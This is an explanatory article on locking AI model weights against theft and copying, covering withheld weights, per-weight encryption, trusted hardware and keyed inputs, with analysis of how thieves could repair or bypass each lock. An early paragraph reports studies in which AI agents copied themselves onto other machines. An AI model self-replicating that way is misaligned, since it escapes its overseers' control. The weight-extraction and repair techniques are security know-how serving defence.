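# AI models that stop working when a piece of them is removed: protection against theft and copying

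## What it means for an AI model to depend on a removable piece

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file can normally run the model. Researchers in machine learning, cryptography and computer hardware have looked for ways to make such a copy worthless by making the model depend on a particular piece. In some designs, the model works only with a separate piece, such as a secret number, a few missing values or one particular chip. In others, the model contains a mark or a check that nobody can remove without ruining the model. Sellers of ordinary software have tried similar methods since around 1980, and pirates learned to get round the simpler ones. Protecting neural networks has an added difficulty, because a thief can retrain a damaged one.

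### What the file contains

The numbers in the file are the model's *weights*. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. In mid-2025 the largest models had between a few hundred billion and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The *architecture* is the layout of the operations, meaning what the network multiplies with what and in which order. *Inference* is running the finished model on a new input. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, usually on a small dataset. Developers use it to adapt a model to a job, and a thief can use it to repair a model that is missing a piece.

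Nothing in an ordinary weights file ties it to a machine or an owner, so the model gives the same answers on a rented server in another country. The American research organisation RAND (2024) counted only two things that a thief needs besides the weights. One is computing power for inference, which it put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a chunk of text, about three quarters of a word). The other is the architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights themselves. Weights are worth stealing because making a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken by newer models.

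The copier may be an outsider who breaks into the developer's servers, or an employee who takes the file. A customer who has paid to run the model on its own machines already has the file, and may want to keep using it after the licence ends. The copier may also be the model itself, when it runs as an agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer without supervision. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found that three of four openly available models could put a full working copy of themselves on another machine. The best model did so in a third of the runs that did not end in a refusal. An agent built on a closed model does not have access to the model's weights. In the experiments of *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), such agents copied only their own software and kept calling the developer's servers for answers. Locking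 the weights does not prevent that kind of copying, but the developer can cut off the agent's access to the servers.

### Guarding the file, and where encryption stops

RAND listed 38 ways to get at a developer's weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and attackers have already used the great majority of them against real targets. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. RAND also counted one certain and one arguable case in which one of the best models of its day had leaked permanently. It proposes five levels of security. At the lower levels, the owner encrypts the weights, keeps them on servers instead of laptops, and logs who accesses them. At the higher levels, staff reach the weights only through narrow interfaces, some of which cap how fast data can leave the server. At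 400 kilobytes an hour, one of RAND's example rates, a terabyte would take about 285 years to leak out. In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet reach the top level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. RAND's newer *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) covers AI systems of every kind and lists familiar controls for weights. The deployment part of RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists role-based access, secure servers, and encryption both in transit and at rest (on the disk), some of it done by hardware.

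Encryption at rest protects a model's weights only until someone loads the model. The processor has to multiply by the actual weights, so the software must decrypt them first. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on numbers that stay encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for inference at this scale. Once the model is loaded, the decrypted weights are in memory, where whoever controls the machine can read them. Encryption at rest therefore protects against a thief who steals a disk without the key, but it does little to stop a customer from copying a model they run on their own machine, because that machine must have the key.

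The usual answer is a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give it three properties. Software outside the area, including the kernel (the core of the operating system), cannot read its memory. Debugging tools do not work inside it. The chip can also sign a statement of what code is running there (attestation), so that the model's owner can release the decryption key only to the right program. The model is still decrypted, but in a place that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to look into. Numerous studies have shown ways around this isolation, according to Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 71 works on models that run on users' own phones and devices in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*. About half of the defences they surveyed were aimed at theft of the model, compared with a quarter of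 the attack papers.

All these measures aim to prevent copying. RAND said it was important to plan for a copy getting out anyway, but left such planning outside the scope of its report. Locked models and unremovable marks are meant for that case.

### A missing piece, or a guard that stays in

Two rather different designs go by the description "remove a piece and the model stops working", and people often confuse them.

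In one case, the owner removes the piece. Before putting the model file anywhere it could be stolen, the owner either takes something out of it, such as some of the weights, or makes it depend on something that was never in it, such as the key to a scrambling of the weights or a pattern that every input must carry. The stolen file fails because it lacks this *withheld piece*. The thief can try to steal the piece separately, guess it, or train a substitute, so the protection depends on how hard the piece is to replace.

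In the other case, the thief removes the piece. The copy contains everything needed for full performance, plus a *built-in guard* added by the owner, which is either a check for authorization or a mark that lets the owner later show where the copy came from. The guard protects the model only if removing it breaks the model, so it has to share the weights that the model uses for its main task. This sharing is called *entanglement*.

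These two designs need different tests. For a withheld piece, the test is whether an attacker with the incomplete file and some data can restore performance. For a built-in guard, the attacker already has a working model, so the test is whether they can disable the guard without much effort or loss of performance. Showing that the model fails when the guard's weights are deleted is useful but incomplete evidence. A thief could instead leave those weights in place and supply the answer the guard checks for, or train a new model on the stolen model's outputs (distillation), which may not copy the guard.

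Some methods combine a withheld piece with a guard in the weights. Suppose that the owner trains a network to give good answers only when the input carries a secret pattern. The pattern is the withheld piece, and a thief may try to find it. The guard is the network's dependence on the pattern, which is stored in the weights. A thief may instead try to remove this dependence by retraining the network, which doesn't require knowing the pattern. Making the pattern long and random protects against guessing but not against retraining.

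The software industry faced many of these problems earlier. A *dongle* is a small device that must be plugged into a computer for a program to run, or to run without restrictions. In the simplest kind, one function in the program checks for the dongle and returns "true" or "false". Pirates edited the program so that the function always returned "true", or wrote a driver that imitated the device. Manufacturers responded with dongles that had their own processors and ran essential parts of the program internally. This made the dongle a withheld piece rather than a guard, in the terms used above, and editing the program was no longer enough because the code the pirate needed was not in it.

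A *node-locked licence* ties a program to one machine by checking an identifier computed from the machine's hardware. Like other guards, it can be bypassed, since a pirate can delete the check or fake the identifier.

*Tamper response* is the third precedent. Some security chips hold cryptographic keys and erase them on detecting that somebody has opened the casing or pushed the voltage or temperature out of range. A few can do so even after losing power. The key is a withheld piece with a physical defence around it. An attacker who owns the chip still has unlimited time, and can buy more chips to practise on. Designers therefore try to ensure that breaking one device does not break the rest, and that the attack costs more than the device is worth. The most sophisticated attacks are estimated to cost several hundred thousand dollars. That may be enough to protect a bank card, but it is much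 less suitable for an AI model, because every machine that runs the model holds the same weights. One successful attack on one chip can release something that cost tens of millions to make.

### The check that a thief can delete

The simplest built-in guard is worth working through, because it uses unbreakable cryptography and protects nothing. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, set it up as a warning. They want an owner to be able to hand out a model for anyone to run while approving each use of it. (Their formal definition of such a model belongs with the cryptography, later on.)

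Call the original model $M$ and the input $x$. The user computes a short fingerprint of the input, $h(x)$, and sends it to the owner. If the owner approves, the user gets back a token $p$, which is a digital signature on that fingerprint. Only someone with the owner's secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can verify it with a matching public key. The program the owner distributes is then

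$$M_{\text{guarded}}(x,p)=\begin{cases}M(x) & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(h(x),p)=\text{true}\\ \text{no output} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each approval is valid for one input, and nobody can forge one. But a thief with *white-box access* can read and change every weight and every step of the computation. The program first verifies the signature, then stops if the result is false, and otherwise runs the model. If the thief deletes the first two steps, the program runs $M$ on every input, with no loss of accuracy and no retraining. The thief can also copy the weights out of the package and load them into any standard inference program, without reading the owner's code.

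A stronger signature scheme or a longer key would not help, because the thief controls what the computer does with the yes-or-no result of verification. The file contains the complete, working weights whether or not verification succeeds.

A developer could instead encrypt the weights and use the token as the decryption key. Someone who has only the file then can't use the model by deleting the check, because the weights are still encrypted. But a customer can save the decrypted weights from memory during one authorized run and never need a token again, unless the decryption happens inside a TEE or something similar.

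Cheng and colleagues conclude that the owner has to build the check into the network's calculations. They also list other attacks. A thief could cut the authorization logic out of the network, interfere with the running program so that it accepts a bad token, or attack the tokens, for example by training a second network to imitate the owner's token generator from tokens already bought. They point out that ordinary software protection carries over poorly because it hides things in branching paths of code, whereas a neural network is a smooth function of its weights. Smoothness makes training possible, and it also helps the thief, who can use training to improve any damaged network through repeated small changes.

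### Four measurements and a baseline

Four quantities are enough to compare almost any two of these schemes. Performance *with the key* shows how much quality an honest user loses to the protection. Performance *without the key* shows how well the copy works for a thief who runs it unchanged. *Repair effort* is the data, computing time and skill a thief needs to make the copy useful without the key. *Overhead* is the extra time, memory or communication each authorized run requires. Cheng and colleagues define numerical bounds closely related to all of these except repair effort. They address repair effort through a separate requirement that no attacker with limited time and a limited number of approved answers can build a free-standing copy. A built-in mark involves no key at run time, so the corresponding figures are the model's performance with the mark in place and its performance after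 a thief has removed it.

Performance without the key is the least informative of the four, although it makes the most striking headline. For example, the owner of an image classifier with 100 equally common classes and 90% accuracy could lock it by secretly shuffling the order of its outputs, so that "cat" comes out as "bicycle" and so on. A random shuffle leaves on average one label in its place, so the locked model scores about 1%, the same as guessing. The network still contains everything it learned about telling the classes apart. There are more than $10^{157}$ possible orders, but a thief does not have to search them. The thief can run a few labelled photographs of each class through the model, note which output lights up, and recover nearly the whole key within hours.

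Here are two further locks on the same classifier, again with invented numbers. The thief has 2,000 labelled images.

| | Lock A | Lock B |
|---|---|---|
| With the key | 89% | 88% |
| Without the key | 1% | 40% |
| After repair training on the 2,000 images | 86% | 45% |
| New model trained on the same 2,000 images, no stolen file | 35% | 35% |
| Extra time per authorized run | 2% | 15% |

Only lock B works, even though its 40% looks weak, but it slows the model for honest users. Lock A looks better in the first two rows, but after repair the thief's copy is only four points short of the original.

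The fourth row is the *baseline without the stolen file*: what the thief could reach with the same data and computing power and no theft. It is the fair comparison, because a lock can only take away what the theft would have added. A thief with 2,000 images is at 35% before stealing anything, so the repaired copy is worth 51 points under lock A and 10 under lock B. If $U$ is the accuracy of the unlocked original, $R$ that of the repaired copy and $B$ the baseline, the share of the theft's value that the lock destroys is

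$$\frac{U-R}{U-B},$$

which comes to 4/55, or about 7%, for lock A and 45/55, or about 82%, for lock B. (If $R$ falls below $B$, the thief does better to throw the stolen file away, and the share is 100%.)

The baseline can change a lot even when the lock stays the same. Suppose that a good general image model is free to download, and that fine-tuning it on the 2,000 images gives 84%. Lock A's repaired copy now scores only two points above the baseline. But an unlocked copy would score only six points above it, so most of the apparent security comes from the stolen model having little advantage over the free one. The amount of data matters too. A thief with 50,000 images might reach 89% by training from scratch, and a repaired copy that also scores 89% would then be very little evidence against the lock. A test at one dataset size is therefore weak evidence for or against a lock, and a curve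 over several sizes, plotted alongside the baseline, is much better.

Hardly any thief could pay to train one of the largest language models from scratch, so the realistic baseline is the best model that anyone can download, plus whatever fine-tuning the thief can afford. Know-how also raises this baseline. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the techniques behind a model, unlike its weights, are generally not a single digital object that an owner can isolate. They are spread over code, documents and people's memories, and some can be explained in a short conversation. An employee who leaves with those techniques can help a competitor build a better model without stealing any files, and locking the weights does not prevent this.

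## Withholding part of the weights or the key that unscrambles them

A model's owner can remove some of the weights from the file and keep them elsewhere. A related method leaves every weight in the file but scrambles them all with a secret key. Both methods work on a finished model without retraining it.

### One missing number

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting a single weight to zero, out of billions, can destroy some language models' ability to write text. They called such weights *super weights*. Removing one raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, about a thousandfold and reduced accuracy on standard tests to the level of guessing. Wesel (2025) gives an example in *Language models are getting harder to kill*. Llama-7B normally answers "mustard" when asked for its favourite condiment,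 but without its super weight it prints a string of unrelated symbols.

Finding a super weight takes one run of the model on one sentence. A program searches the input and output of a particular matrix in each layer for a very large number in both. The positions of those two numbers give the row and column of a candidate weight. The researcher then sets that weight to zero and checks whether the model breaks.

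Later tests show that super weights are common but not universal. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag zeroed the one to six weights that Yu and colleagues had listed in each of five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all five. In Mistral-7B, removing one weight cut accuracy on a four-choice science exam from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would score. But a model can still pick the most likely of four fixed answers after damage that ruins its free writing. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from under 10 to about 42,000, while its score on the same exam fell from 73.3% to 60.5%.

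In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights they could find, with no effect. One of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has larger top weights than OLMo-1B, which does collapse. Size alone therefore doesn't identify a super weight, though these five models may have some that a search for spikes would find. Wesel tested *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. Three of them still worked without any of their candidate super weights, but Qwen3-MoE didn't. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a similar dependence on a few whole subnetworks.

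A super weight would make a very poor key, and a lock needs to withhold much more. A weight stored in 16 bits has only 65,536 possible values, so a thief could try them all, and a zero in a matrix of nonzero numbers is easy to spot. Yu and colleagues have also published an index of super-weight positions for common open models. If the owner built the stolen model by fine-tuning a *public checkpoint*, a freely available model, the thief may be able to copy the missing number from there. Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned models with LoRA, a popular method that adds small structured corrections to selected matrices. They did not apply it to the matrices that hold the super weights, so those weights kept their original values.

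### Locking a network with its strongest filters

In November 2025, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, described AdaLoc, a lock that withholds about a twentieth of a network. It builds on an earlier lock that Wang, Ma and colleagues presented in *CoreLocker* in May 2024. Both work on whole filters or neurons. A *filter* is a small grid of weights that slides over an image and produces a map of where some pattern appears. A *neuron* in a text model does a comparable job with a row of weights. AdaLoc has four steps:

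1. In each layer, the owner adds up the absolute values of the weights in each filter and ranks the filters by the total. A filter with the weights 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1 scores 1.0.
2. The top 5% of filters become the key, together with the weights in the next layer that read their outputs.
3. The owner sets all these weights to zero in the file and keeps the original values elsewhere. Writing the values back unlocks the model.
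4. To adapt the model to a new task, the owner trains only the weights in the key and freezes the rest.

In symbols, with $\theta^*$ for the old weights, $\mathcal{L}$ for the training error and $(x_r, y_r)$ for the $n$ new examples, the fourth step is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_r;\theta),\,y_r\big)\quad\text{subject to }\theta_j=\theta_j^*\text{ for every weight } j \text{ outside the key.}$$

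AdaLoc adds this step to CoreLocker. A customer who already has the locked file needs only the new key values after each update.

The restriction lowers accuracy on images very little for authorized users. Wang and colleagues tested three image networks (DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and ConvNeXt-V2) on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on two other collections, one of objects and one of flowers. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-152 reached 88.88% accuracy when only the key was trained and 87.35% when all the weights were trained. Training a random 5% of the neurons gave 28.57%, and training the weakest 5% gave 10.31%. A key of 1 to 4% was enough for CIFAR-10, which is easier and has 10 classes, but not for DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100.

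Text was harder. The models tested were BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which classify text rather than write it. On one sentiment test, all three came within about two points of full training, but on a set of tweets DeBERTa fell from 74.5% with full training to 66.2% with the key. On a third task, a yes-or-no test of whether a sentence answers a question, even full training reached only about 61%, so the key's slightly higher scores mean little.

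Without the key, accuracy falls to chance. A Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100 dropped from 81.4% to 1.2%, and BERT on a four-class news task dropped from 87.2% to 25.3%. The earlier CoreLocker tests gave the same result for DenseNet-40, ResNet-164 and VGG-19 on three image datasets, always with 5% of the network removed. Removing only 0.5% of the ResNet leaves a model with 50–55% accuracy, which an owner could offer as a free sample. CoreLocker can rank filters by the sum of their absolute weights, as AdaLoc does. As a shortcut, it can instead use the scaling factor that the network has already learned for each filter's output in a step called batch normalization.

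### Damaging a few weights instead

NNSplitter needs a far smaller key than CoreLocker because it adds harmful values instead of removing useful ones. In *NNSplitter*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score) to train a program that picks a few filters in each layer. A second step alters some of those filters' weights to make the network as wrong as possible, and the program's reward is the resulting drop in accuracy.

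The owner may alter only weights very close to one typical value, about −0.0012 for a ResNet-18 network. Since these weights were nearly equal to begin with, the key needs only their positions and that one number, not each original value. The new values stay within 95% of the network's normal range, so a thief can't pick them out by size. Changing 275 of ResNet-18's 11 million weights lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.07% to 10%. The same number of changes at random positions left it at 91.35%.

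AdaLoc did far better than these older locks in a direct comparison, though much of the gap is due to the setup. Wang and colleagues took a ResNet-152 trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, locked it in each of four ways, and adapted it to other tasks. After the model was adapted to CIFAR-100, its accuracy without the key was 1.02% with AdaLoc, 76.26% with CoreLocker and 86.20% with NNSplitter. The fourth lock, AdvParams, which slightly changes the few weights that most affect the model's errors, did worst at 87.01%.

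Under the three older locks, adaptation trained the whole locked network on the new data, which also repaired the damage from locking. Under AdaLoc, adaptation trained only the key, which the owner then removed again. CoreLocker and AdaLoc rank filters similarly, so most of the 75-point difference between them must come from this restriction. An owner using one of the older locks could avoid the problem by unlocking the model before each update and relocking it afterwards, but would then have to send out a whole new file.

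The 95% of the weights that stay in AdaLoc's file were never trained on CIFAR-100 images. Apart perhaps from a new output layer, the thief has a digit-reading network with some weights missing, which shouldn't be expected to sort photographs into 100 classes. This protects the update well, since everything the model learned about the new task is in the key. But the 1.02% result is weak evidence of how much damage removing the weights does by itself. The tests on the Vision Transformer and BERT are better evidence, because they involved no change of task.

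### How much a thief can relearn

All these locks bring accuracy down to chance, so the useful comparison is what happens after repair training. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

| | NNSplitter (VGG-11) | CoreLocker (VGG-19) | AdaLoc (ResNet-152) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weights or filters in the key | 0.003% | 5% | 5% |
| With the key | 92.4% | 93.5% | 91.3% |
| Without the key | 10.8% | about 10% | 10.0% |
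| Images used for repair | 5,000 | 5,000 | up to 10,000 |
| After repair training | 48.8% | about 39.5% | 26.6% |

On CIFAR-100 the repaired AdaLoc copy reached only 6.1%, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it reached 28.3%.

These numbers look excellent for the owner, perhaps suspiciously so. None of the tests compares them with what a thief could achieve without the stolen file, and by that measure the repaired copies were worth nothing. An ordinary network trained from scratch on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images will usually beat every figure in the last row. A thief could also start from a free network already trained on a large image collection, as Wang and colleagues did.

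That could mean that the locks destroyed everything of value. It could also mean that the attack was a poor one, and for AdaLoc there is a specific reason to suspect this. Take a zeroed filter and a zeroed weight $v$ in the next layer that reads the filter's output $y$. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, and by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v}\propto y=0,\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial(\text{filter's weights})}\propto v=0.$$

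Unless a bias term keeps some signal going, neither weight changes, however long the thief trains, and the rest of the damaged network has to do all the learning. A thief who noticed this would replace the zeros with small random numbers or with values from a public checkpoint before training. Either takes a few lines of code. Wang and colleagues tested only plain fine-tuning and left for later work the case of a thief who exploits knowledge of the selection rule. They also point out that such a thief can find the positions of the key's weights in the locked file, because those are the weights set to zero.

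A failed repair can make a protected model look safer than it is. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) tested disguised language models and found that fine-tuning from the disguised weights did worse than starting from the public model, but a better attack recovered nearly everything.

Zhou and colleagues also tested where to alter the network. When they altered only the first layer of VGG-11, accuracy collapsed just as far, but fine-tuning on a tenth of the data restored it. Altering only the last layer barely hurt accuracy. Changes spread over all layers were harder to undo by fine-tuning. Changes to the filters' weights were also harder to undo than changes to the network's normalization settings; after 5,504 changes to those settings, a stolen copy recovered to 59.15% accuracy. They also tested whether a thief could repair the network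 by clipping, which cuts every unusually large weight down to a limit, but this never raised accuracy to 50%.

*Pruning* means deleting weights that seem unimportant. Researchers use it to attack locks that corrupt weights, because it may delete the corrupted ones. In the CoreLocker tests, Wang and colleagues pruned up to 40% of the locked networks and recovered about one point of accuracy at most, which they took as a sign of strong resilience. But CoreLocker removes weights rather than corrupting them, and deleting more could hardly bring them back. The AdaLoc paper has no pruning test of its own and relies on this one.

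### What the mathematics proves

Both CoreLocker and AdaLoc come with a theorem that is meant to explain why removing the key ruins the model. For a network with $L$ layers of $N$ neurons each, it puts a ceiling on the variance (the spread) of the output for an input $x$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{output})\ \le\ \|x\|^2\,(B^2N)^L\prod_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{Var}\big(W^{(l)}\big)\;+\;\text{terms from the biases.}$$

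$W^{(l)}$ stands for the weights of layer $l$, and $B$ is an upper limit on the slope of the network's activation function. For ReLU, the most common activation function, $B$ is 1. If the owner removes the largest weights in each layer, a share $a$ of the total, each layer loses at least a share $a$ of its variance. In a network with $L$ layers, the main term therefore shrinks to at most $(1-a)^L$ of its former size. With $a=0.05$, this limit is about 0.08 for 50 layers and about 0.0004 for 152 layers. Wang and colleagues argue that the network therefore approaches one that gives the same output for every input.

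This doesn't follow, because a classifier picks the class with the highest score, and smaller scores can still be in the same order. If the scores for cat, dog and horse are 4, 1 and 0.5, and all three shrink to a quarter, the answer is still cat. A network can even fit the theorem and lose no accuracy. If every weight in a ReLU network without biases is made 2.5% smaller, each layer's variance falls by 5% and the bound shrinks by the same factor of $0.95^L$, but the network classifies every image as it did before.

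The CoreLocker experiments also contain a counterexample. Removing a *random* 5% of the weights also removes about 5% of each layer's variance on average, which makes the variance factor about 0.0002 for ResNet-164. By this argument the network should be useless, but it still scored 85.23% on CIFAR-10, down from 94.71%. The variance factor misses something important about the strongest filters.

The argument has other gaps. The theorem treats the weights as random and measures how the output for one fixed image varies across draws of the weights. A network is useless if its output doesn't vary from image to image, which the theorem doesn't measure. The theorem's upper bound is also very high. With a common way of choosing starting weights, their variance is $2/N$, so the main term contains a factor of $2^L$. For 50 layers, removing the key lowers that factor from about $10^{15}$ to about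 $10^{14}$, so we can infer very little about the actual outputs from the bound.

The evidence for the locks comes from measurements, including one on depth. Wang and colleagues trained 80 plain networks of different sizes on handwritten digits and removed just 0.002% of the weights from each. Most of those with more than six hidden layers and more than 3,000 neurons per layer lost over half their accuracy. Adding a layer increased the damage about as much as adding 1,000 neurons to every layer. This fits the idea that errors build up from layer to layer, though the theorem doesn't prove it.

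### Finding the original weights, or any that work

Both papers also say that a thief could not feasibly reconstruct the missing weights. They cite an estimate that IBM's Summit supercomputer would need millions of years to crack a multi-layer network. *Turn Passive to Active*, a survey of such methods by Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2023), attributes the estimate to work by Lin and colleagues on a different lock, which swaps the positions of the weights.

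Even a correct estimate of this sort would apply to *exact recovery*, which means getting back the same numbers the owner removed. A thief needs only *functional repair*, which means training the network to reach any set of numbers that makes it work well enough. There are always many such sets. For example, reordering the 1,000 neurons of a layer, along with their connections, changes the file but none of the outputs, and there are about $10^{2567}$ possible orders.

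AdaLoc itself depends on being able to find new key values by training. Its owner replaces the old key values this way, with the other 95% of the network frozen, and the resulting model works. The owner starts from the old key and has all the data. A thief is held back by having neither, and the number of possible keys doesn't measure how much protection that gives.

It is less clear whether either side could do this with a language model. Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 super weights in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B and froze all the other weights. Accuracy on the science exam fell to about 25%, no better than guessing. In a single run, training 4,096 random positions in the same matrices of OLMo-1B raised its accuracy from 60.65% to 64.18%. A structured update to whole matrices reached 68.77%.

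This is nearly the reverse of the AdaLoc result, where training the strongest neurons worked well and training random ones worked badly. The experiments differ a lot, since 4,096 scattered numbers are about 0.0003% of OLMo-1B, while AdaLoc trains 5% of whole filters or neurons. Still, an owner can't assume the weights most important to a language model are also the best ones to update. Wang and colleagues did not test models that generate text, and say such models may have smaller or less stable keys.

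### Scrambling every weight

If the trouble with a partial lock is the useful 95% that stays in the file, an obvious answer is to leave nothing readable. Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, with two co-authors, encrypt each weight separately. The owner picks one short master key $\mathcal{K}$. A *key schedule*, which is a fixed recipe for stretching a short key into a long series of keys, turns it into a separate key $k_i$ for each weight $w_i$. The locked weight is

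$$w_i'=\mathrm{Sbox}\,[\,w_i\oplus k_i\,].$$

The sign $\oplus$ stands for XOR, which flips each bit of the weight where the key has a 1. An *S-box* (substitution box) is a table that replaces each value with another in an irregular way. Alam and Mukhopadhyay used the table and the key schedule from AES, the standard encryption method. If a byte of a weight is 18 and its key byte is 65, XOR gives 83, and the AES table replaces 83 with 237. To unlock the weight, the user looks up 237 in the reverse table to get 83, then applies XOR with 65 again to get 18.

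The right key therefore restores the original accuracy. With 100 random wrong keys, the locked networks averaged about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing on these ten-class tasks. Accuracy also stayed at chance after repair training on 10% of the data. Alam and Mukhopadhyay cite an earlier lock, built into hardware, where a thief with the same share of the data brought accuracy back up to 78.53% on CIFAR-10. The results for the newer lock come from three small networks, the largest with 1.25 million weights. In the repair test, the thief again started from the scrambled weights, though random ones would have been a better starting point.

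If every weight is encrypted, a thief without the key should learn nothing from the file except the architecture. But Deep-Lock's encryption is weaker than full AES, which repeats its scrambling over many rounds. The table is public, so anyone who knows an original weight can compute its key $k_i$ directly. A thief might know some weights if the owner fine-tuned a public checkpoint and left part of it unchanged. The AES key schedule is also reversible, and in the 128-bit version, sixteen key bytes in a row are enough to compute all the others. If Deep-Lock extends the schedule in the usual way, a handful of known weights would therefore unlock the whole model. An owner can avoid this by using ordinary, complete encryption, such as full AES.

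Deep-Lock also shares a weakness with encryption on disk. Whichever cipher it uses, the weights have to be readable while the model runs. Alam and Mukhopadhyay criticise ordinary product keys because the unlocked software stays in memory after the check, where anyone can steal it. They say Deep-Lock avoids this because the user must supply the key for every query and the program decrypts the weights afresh each time. This shortens the exposure, but someone who controls the machine can still pause the program during a query and copy the decrypted weights, layer by layer if necessary, or record the master key as it comes in. Alam and Mukhopadhyay suggest keeping the key in a security chip, and assume that the thief can't extract it.

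Decrypting for every query also takes longer as models grow. The delay was already noticeable on the largest of the three test networks, though dedicated hardware could reduce it. Running an ordinary language model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each would mean decrypting 14 gigabytes for each token it writes. Whoever runs it will be strongly tempted to decrypt once and leave the result in memory.

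Zhou and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both raise this objection to encrypted models, and it also applies to withheld weights. Once someone writes an AdaLoc key back into the network in ordinary memory, the complete model can be copied from there. All these locks therefore rely on a TEE to hold the key and keep it apart from the rest of the model while the model runs.

### A key of 0.7 gigabytes

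For a language model with 7 billion weights, a 5% key contains 350 million numbers. At two bytes each, that comes to

$$7\times10^{9}\times0.05\times2\ \text{bytes}=0.7\ \text{gigabytes}.$$

The positions add little to the key's size because the key consists of whole neurons, and the zeros in the file reveal the positions anyway. Deep-Lock's master key is 16 bytes if it uses 128-bit AES, and NNSplitter's key for ResNet-18 is about a kilobyte.

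The 0.7-gigabyte key fits easily on a disk but may be hard to store in protected memory. Wang and colleagues estimate that the kind of TEE found in phones gives an application around 10 megabytes of secure memory, and the key is 70 times that size. They suggest using a smaller share of the weights or storing them less precisely. Using a smaller share makes the missing part easier to relearn, and storing the weights less precisely may reduce accuracy.

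AdaLoc's clearest practical benefit for the owner is that an update means sending only the 0.7-gigabyte key instead of the whole 14-gigabyte model. Sending the key takes just under a minute on a 100-megabit connection. However, its small size also makes it easier to steal. At RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, the whole model would take four years to leak out of a server, while the key would take only ten weeks.

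The owner could encrypt the 0.7 gigabytes and hand out a 16-byte key, but could also encrypt the whole 14-gigabyte file the same way. Full encryption protects better against a thief who has only the file, because it leaves no working part of the model to repair. Partial encryption is useful when the owner wants to send small updates, offer a weakened free version, or keep only a small part of the model in protected hardware.

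Revoking a key is the hardest part. Wang and colleagues recommend changing the key after each update so that the old key won't unlock the new version. But the old key still unlocks the old version, and a customer who has saved the unlocked weights doesn't need a key. The old version is also an excellent starting point for imitating the new one, since the two differ in only 5% of their weights.

Since all customers share one key, the owner can't cut off a single customer or tell who leaked it. Giving each customer a file with different weights missing would be worse, because customers could recover some of the missing weights by combining their locked files, without anyone leaking a key. If each file is missing a random half of the strongest 10% of neurons, two customers' combined files are missing only about 2.5% of all neurons, and five customers' about 0.3%.

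## Training a network to work only on keyed or approved inputs

An owner can leave every weight in the file unscrambled and train the network to work only on inputs that carry a secret key. The user applies the key to each photograph or sentence rather than to the model. Most of these methods come from research on image classifiers, and the usual test is again CIFAR-10, where random guessing scores 10%. A survey by Xue and colleagues lists 17 schemes for controlling who can use a network. Nine separate permitted users from everyone else but do not distinguish between permitted users.

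### Shuffled pixels

The simplest design comes from AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*. It has four steps:

1. The owner cuts every training image into small square blocks, for example of 4×4 pixels.
2. Each pixel has three colour values, so a 4×4 block becomes a list of 48 numbers.
3. A secret key fixes a new order for the 48 numbers, and the owner applies the same order to every block.
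4. The owner puts the blocks back together and trains the network on these shuffled images only.

An authorized user shuffles each new picture in the same way before feeding it to the network. This takes almost no time and needs no change to the network's design. AprilPyone and Kiya trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with three block sizes. An unprotected network scored 95.45%.

| Accuracy | 2×2 blocks | 4×4 blocks | 8×8 blocks |
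|---|---|---|---|
| Right key | 94.7% | 92.3% | 87.0% |
| Wrong key | 25.8% | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| Plain images | 34.4% | 27.1% | 15.7% |
| Retrained to a new key, 100 images | 18.6% | 13.3% | 12.6% |
| Retrained to a new key, 500 images | 34.4% | 30.5% | 33.1% |
| Retrained to a new key, 1,000 images | 46.5% | 45.5% | 40.2% |

Larger blocks lock the model more tightly but reduce accuracy more for honest users. They also allow more keys. A 2×2 block has 12 numbers and so about 479 million possible orders, few enough for a computer to try them all. A 4×4 block has about $10^{61}$ possible orders.

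A thief could work out the order gradually by swapping two positions, keeping the swap if accuracy rises, and repeating. AprilPyone and Kiya mention that a thief might improve a key this way, but leave it for future work. More directly, the thief could put an extra layer in front of the stolen network and train only that layer. Reordering 48 numbers is a linear operation, so a single layer with 48×48 = 2,304 weights can do it.

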